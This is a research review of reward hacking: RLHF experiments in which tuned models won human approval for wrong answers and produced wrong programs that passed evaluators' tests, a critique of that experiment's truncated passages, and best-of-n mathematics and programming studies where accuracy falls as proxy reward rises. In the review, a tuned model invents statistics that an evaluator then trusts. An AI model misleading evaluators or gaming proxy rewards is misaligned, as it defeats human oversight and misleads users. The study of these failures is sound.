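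Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from the reference model or the tuned one.

### Why approval looked like progress

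Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes. The last two columns of the table show the rise in approval separately for wrong and right outputs.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Rise in evaluators' error rate (points) | Part of the rise from wrong outputs | Part from right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 15.6 | 10.8 | −4.8 |
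| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.4 | −0.1 |

Wen and colleagues don't report how the extra approval divides between right and wrong outputs, but it follows from their figures if correctness stayed exactly the same. Each wrong output that gains approval adds one evaluation error, and each right output that gains approval removes one. The increase in approved wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in errors. On this estimate, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, and in the task-specific run people approved right answers less often than before.

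The researchers also compared the reference and tuned models on only the questions that both got wrong. In the task-specific run, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the reference model's wrong answers and 65.1% of the tuned model's. The acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Since both models answered the same questions, harder questions can't explain why evaluators missed more of the tuned model's mistakes.

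Someone who plotted the training reward against human approval would have seen both rise and concluded that tuning was working. The proxy–gold gap would have been little help in detecting the problem, because the proxy and the evaluators made the same error. In programming, the training reward was based on two easy tests, and the evaluators mostly checked programs in a similar way. The tuned model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the reference model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

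In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The reference model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easier to find. In this case, a gold measure based on human approval would have scored the worse program higher.

On the reading questions, both models made up evidence. The reference model's evidence was often irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The tuned model argued more consistently. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

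The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But their judgments were a weak gold measure even before tuning, since they misjudged 41–43% of the reference model's reading answers, and random guessing would misjudge 50%. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could only search it for support. The human raters of Reddit summaries had an easier job because they could read the whole post.

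Approval can also understate gains in correctness. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the training reward, and correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not encourage better arguments, so people were often unsure about correct answers.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post published through the ICLR machine-learning conference. They had planned to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its result with the original code and the general reward model, as training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. However, their tuned models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original reference model already answered B 88.5%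 of the time.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated about 86–88% of them as insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the full passage, so the estimate is probably not far off.

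The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in their summary of the training data, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission. Without the passage, a reward model can score how good an argument sounds but has little information about whether it is true.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the model give its reasons before its answer, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward rose. In the original run, by their reading, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

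Because they changed several things at once, they also ran the new set-up with the passages cut again and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the 23-point gain depended on the text. Accuracy didn't fall either, and they conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as training reward rising while correctness falls. If reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the proxy–gold gap still grows, and Wen and colleagues had mainly reported flat correctness.

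Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. Human judges in earlier work didn't have the whole passage either, they said, and people with little time can't check a long article. They added that popular training software often truncates its inputs.

This describes some real supervision reasonably well, but it fits their own experiment poorly. Their evaluators could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier work also had other aids for checking an argument. The reply also contains no reason for making the language model itself answer without most of the text.

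In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. Each of their runs took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They did find that the code for the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, but nobody has measured how much of the effect it explains.

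Missing text can explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but people with the passage in front of them still accepted many more wrong answers after tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human approval can rise without any improvement in correctness, but weak evidence that ordinary tuning usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in systems tuned on users' ratings.

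### When approval and correctness separated

Neither study reports KL. Wen and colleagues tested only the reference model and the finished one, so their results can't show when approval and correctness separated. Correctness might have stayed flat throughout training, or risen by several points in the first nat of KL and then fallen back.

The covariance rule that predicts the growth of sycophancy suggests a tentative answer for the reading runs. If neither the language model nor the reward model has the text, a response's score can correlate only weakly with whether its answer is right. Tuning would then hardly change correctness, even at the start, but would make persuasive arguments more common from the first step, so almost all of the early gain would come from persuasion. With the full text, correct answers presumably score higher on average, and light tuning should make them more common.

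Chandna and colleagues tracked accuracy during training, but by training step rather than KL. In the run with full passages, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% over 536 steps, but it dipped during the first 75. (The 49% and 72% come from separate evaluations before and after tuning.) They attribute the dip to responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer, which became more common while the model was learning the new format. On a plot of accuracy, this would look like an early fall in gold reward, as it may have in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal questions, but it had little to do with the model learning to make its answers look good.

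### Choosing the best of n mathematics answers

Best-of-n makes low KL easier to study because n determines the KL. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K). Four publicly available reward models scored the same answers. The table gives the n at which accuracy peaked, the KL at that n from the best-of-n formula, and the accuracy lost between the peak and n = 256.

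| Reward model | MATH-500: n at peak | Loss by n = 256 (points) | GSM8K: n at peak | Loss by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | 24 (2.2 nats) | 0.5 | 12 (1.6 nats) | 0.7 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 160 (4.1 nats) | 0.1 | 12 (1.6 nats) | 0.5 |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 256 (4.5 nats) | none | 24 (2.2 nats) | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 64 (3.2 nats) | 0.5 | 16 (1.8 nats) | 0.3 |

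Accuracy rose and then dipped in seven of the eight cases, but none of the dips was large enough to distinguish from chance, so the pattern is better described as a rise followed by levelling off. The exact n at the peak of such a flat curve doesn't mean much.

One of the reward models, Tülu 3's, did much worse when Gui and colleagues gave it answers to MATH-500 without the questions, which is a little like scoring arguments without the passage. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 (0.6 nats) and had dropped by 6.0 points at n = 256. But this condition also presented the answer as if a user had written it. When they kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a short placeholder, the peak moved to n = 96 and the loss shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. So the missing question alone doesn't account for the early peak. People can often tell that a calculation is sound without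 seeing the question, but this is harder with a claim about a story.

Part of the 6-point loss may reflect answer formatting rather than weaker mathematical ability. The top-scoring answers in that condition were less likely to contain a final answer that the checking program could extract, and the program may count a correct solution in the wrong format as a failure.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, tested selection over much larger samples, with 10,000 responses per problem across several language models, mostly on mathematics with some programming. For the four reward models with published figures, overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats. With the best of them, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192.

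They also give results for a subset in which reward hacking occurred. Accuracy on this subset peaked at n = 256 (4.5 nats) for two of the reward models and at n = 512 (5.2 nats) for another. For the fourth, it was already falling from n = 32 (2.5 nats), the smallest n reported. Some of the later declines were large, such as one from 16.3% to 3.7%. The researchers chose this subset because accuracy declined on it, so the results show how large a fall can be but not how common falls are.

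*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports a further example from outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

### Why the fall comes late, and when it doesn't

Yano and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The incorrect answers therefore catch up when

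μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

For accuracy to rise and then fall, correct answers must score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers must vary more. On GSM8K, one Skywork reward model gave correct answers an average score of 4.2 and incorrect answers 1.1, with standard deviations of about 1.4 and 2.3. With these figures, the formula gives an n* of about 280, or 4.6 nats. This is only a rough guide, since individual problems differ from these averages and the formula ignores how many of the answers are correct.

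When answers are either right or wrong, the correlation rule for light selection means that selection at n = 2 improves accuracy exactly when the correct answer scores higher in more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer.

In 11% of Yano and colleagues' combinations of problem and language model, incorrect answers had a higher average score than correct ones. If the scores are roughly normal, even the lightest selection lowers accuracy on those problems, although average accuracy over all problems rises. In another 71%, correct answers scored higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers varied more, so accuracy should rise and then eventually fall, perhaps only at an n larger than any developer would use.

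Programming provides clearer cases of an immediate fall in accuracy. Gui and colleagues also analysed a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average. All six were on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs.

| Reward model | How often a correct program outscored an incorrect one | n at peak accuracy | Loss by n = 32 (points) |
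|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

The results match the rule for n = 2. Where correct programs won more than half of the comparisons, accuracy rose at n = 2 before falling. Where they won fewer than half, accuracy was highest with a single random program and fell as soon as selection began. This happened even with the Nemotron reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. The losses for Skywork Llama 8B and InternLM2 1.8B are less certain than the other four.

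The outcome also depended on which language model wrote the programs. When Eurus selected among programs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, performance fell 1.1 points between the peak and n = 32. It fell 17.8 points on programs from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A developer who had tested the reward model on one language model's programs could easily have been misled about how well it would work on the other's.

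The highest-scoring wrong programs looked better than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to describe what the function does, and more often came with an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks that might have exposed the mistake. Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the high scores. Still, a person skimming the programs might well have preferred the same ones, and could then have mistaken even the immediate falls in accuracy for improvement.
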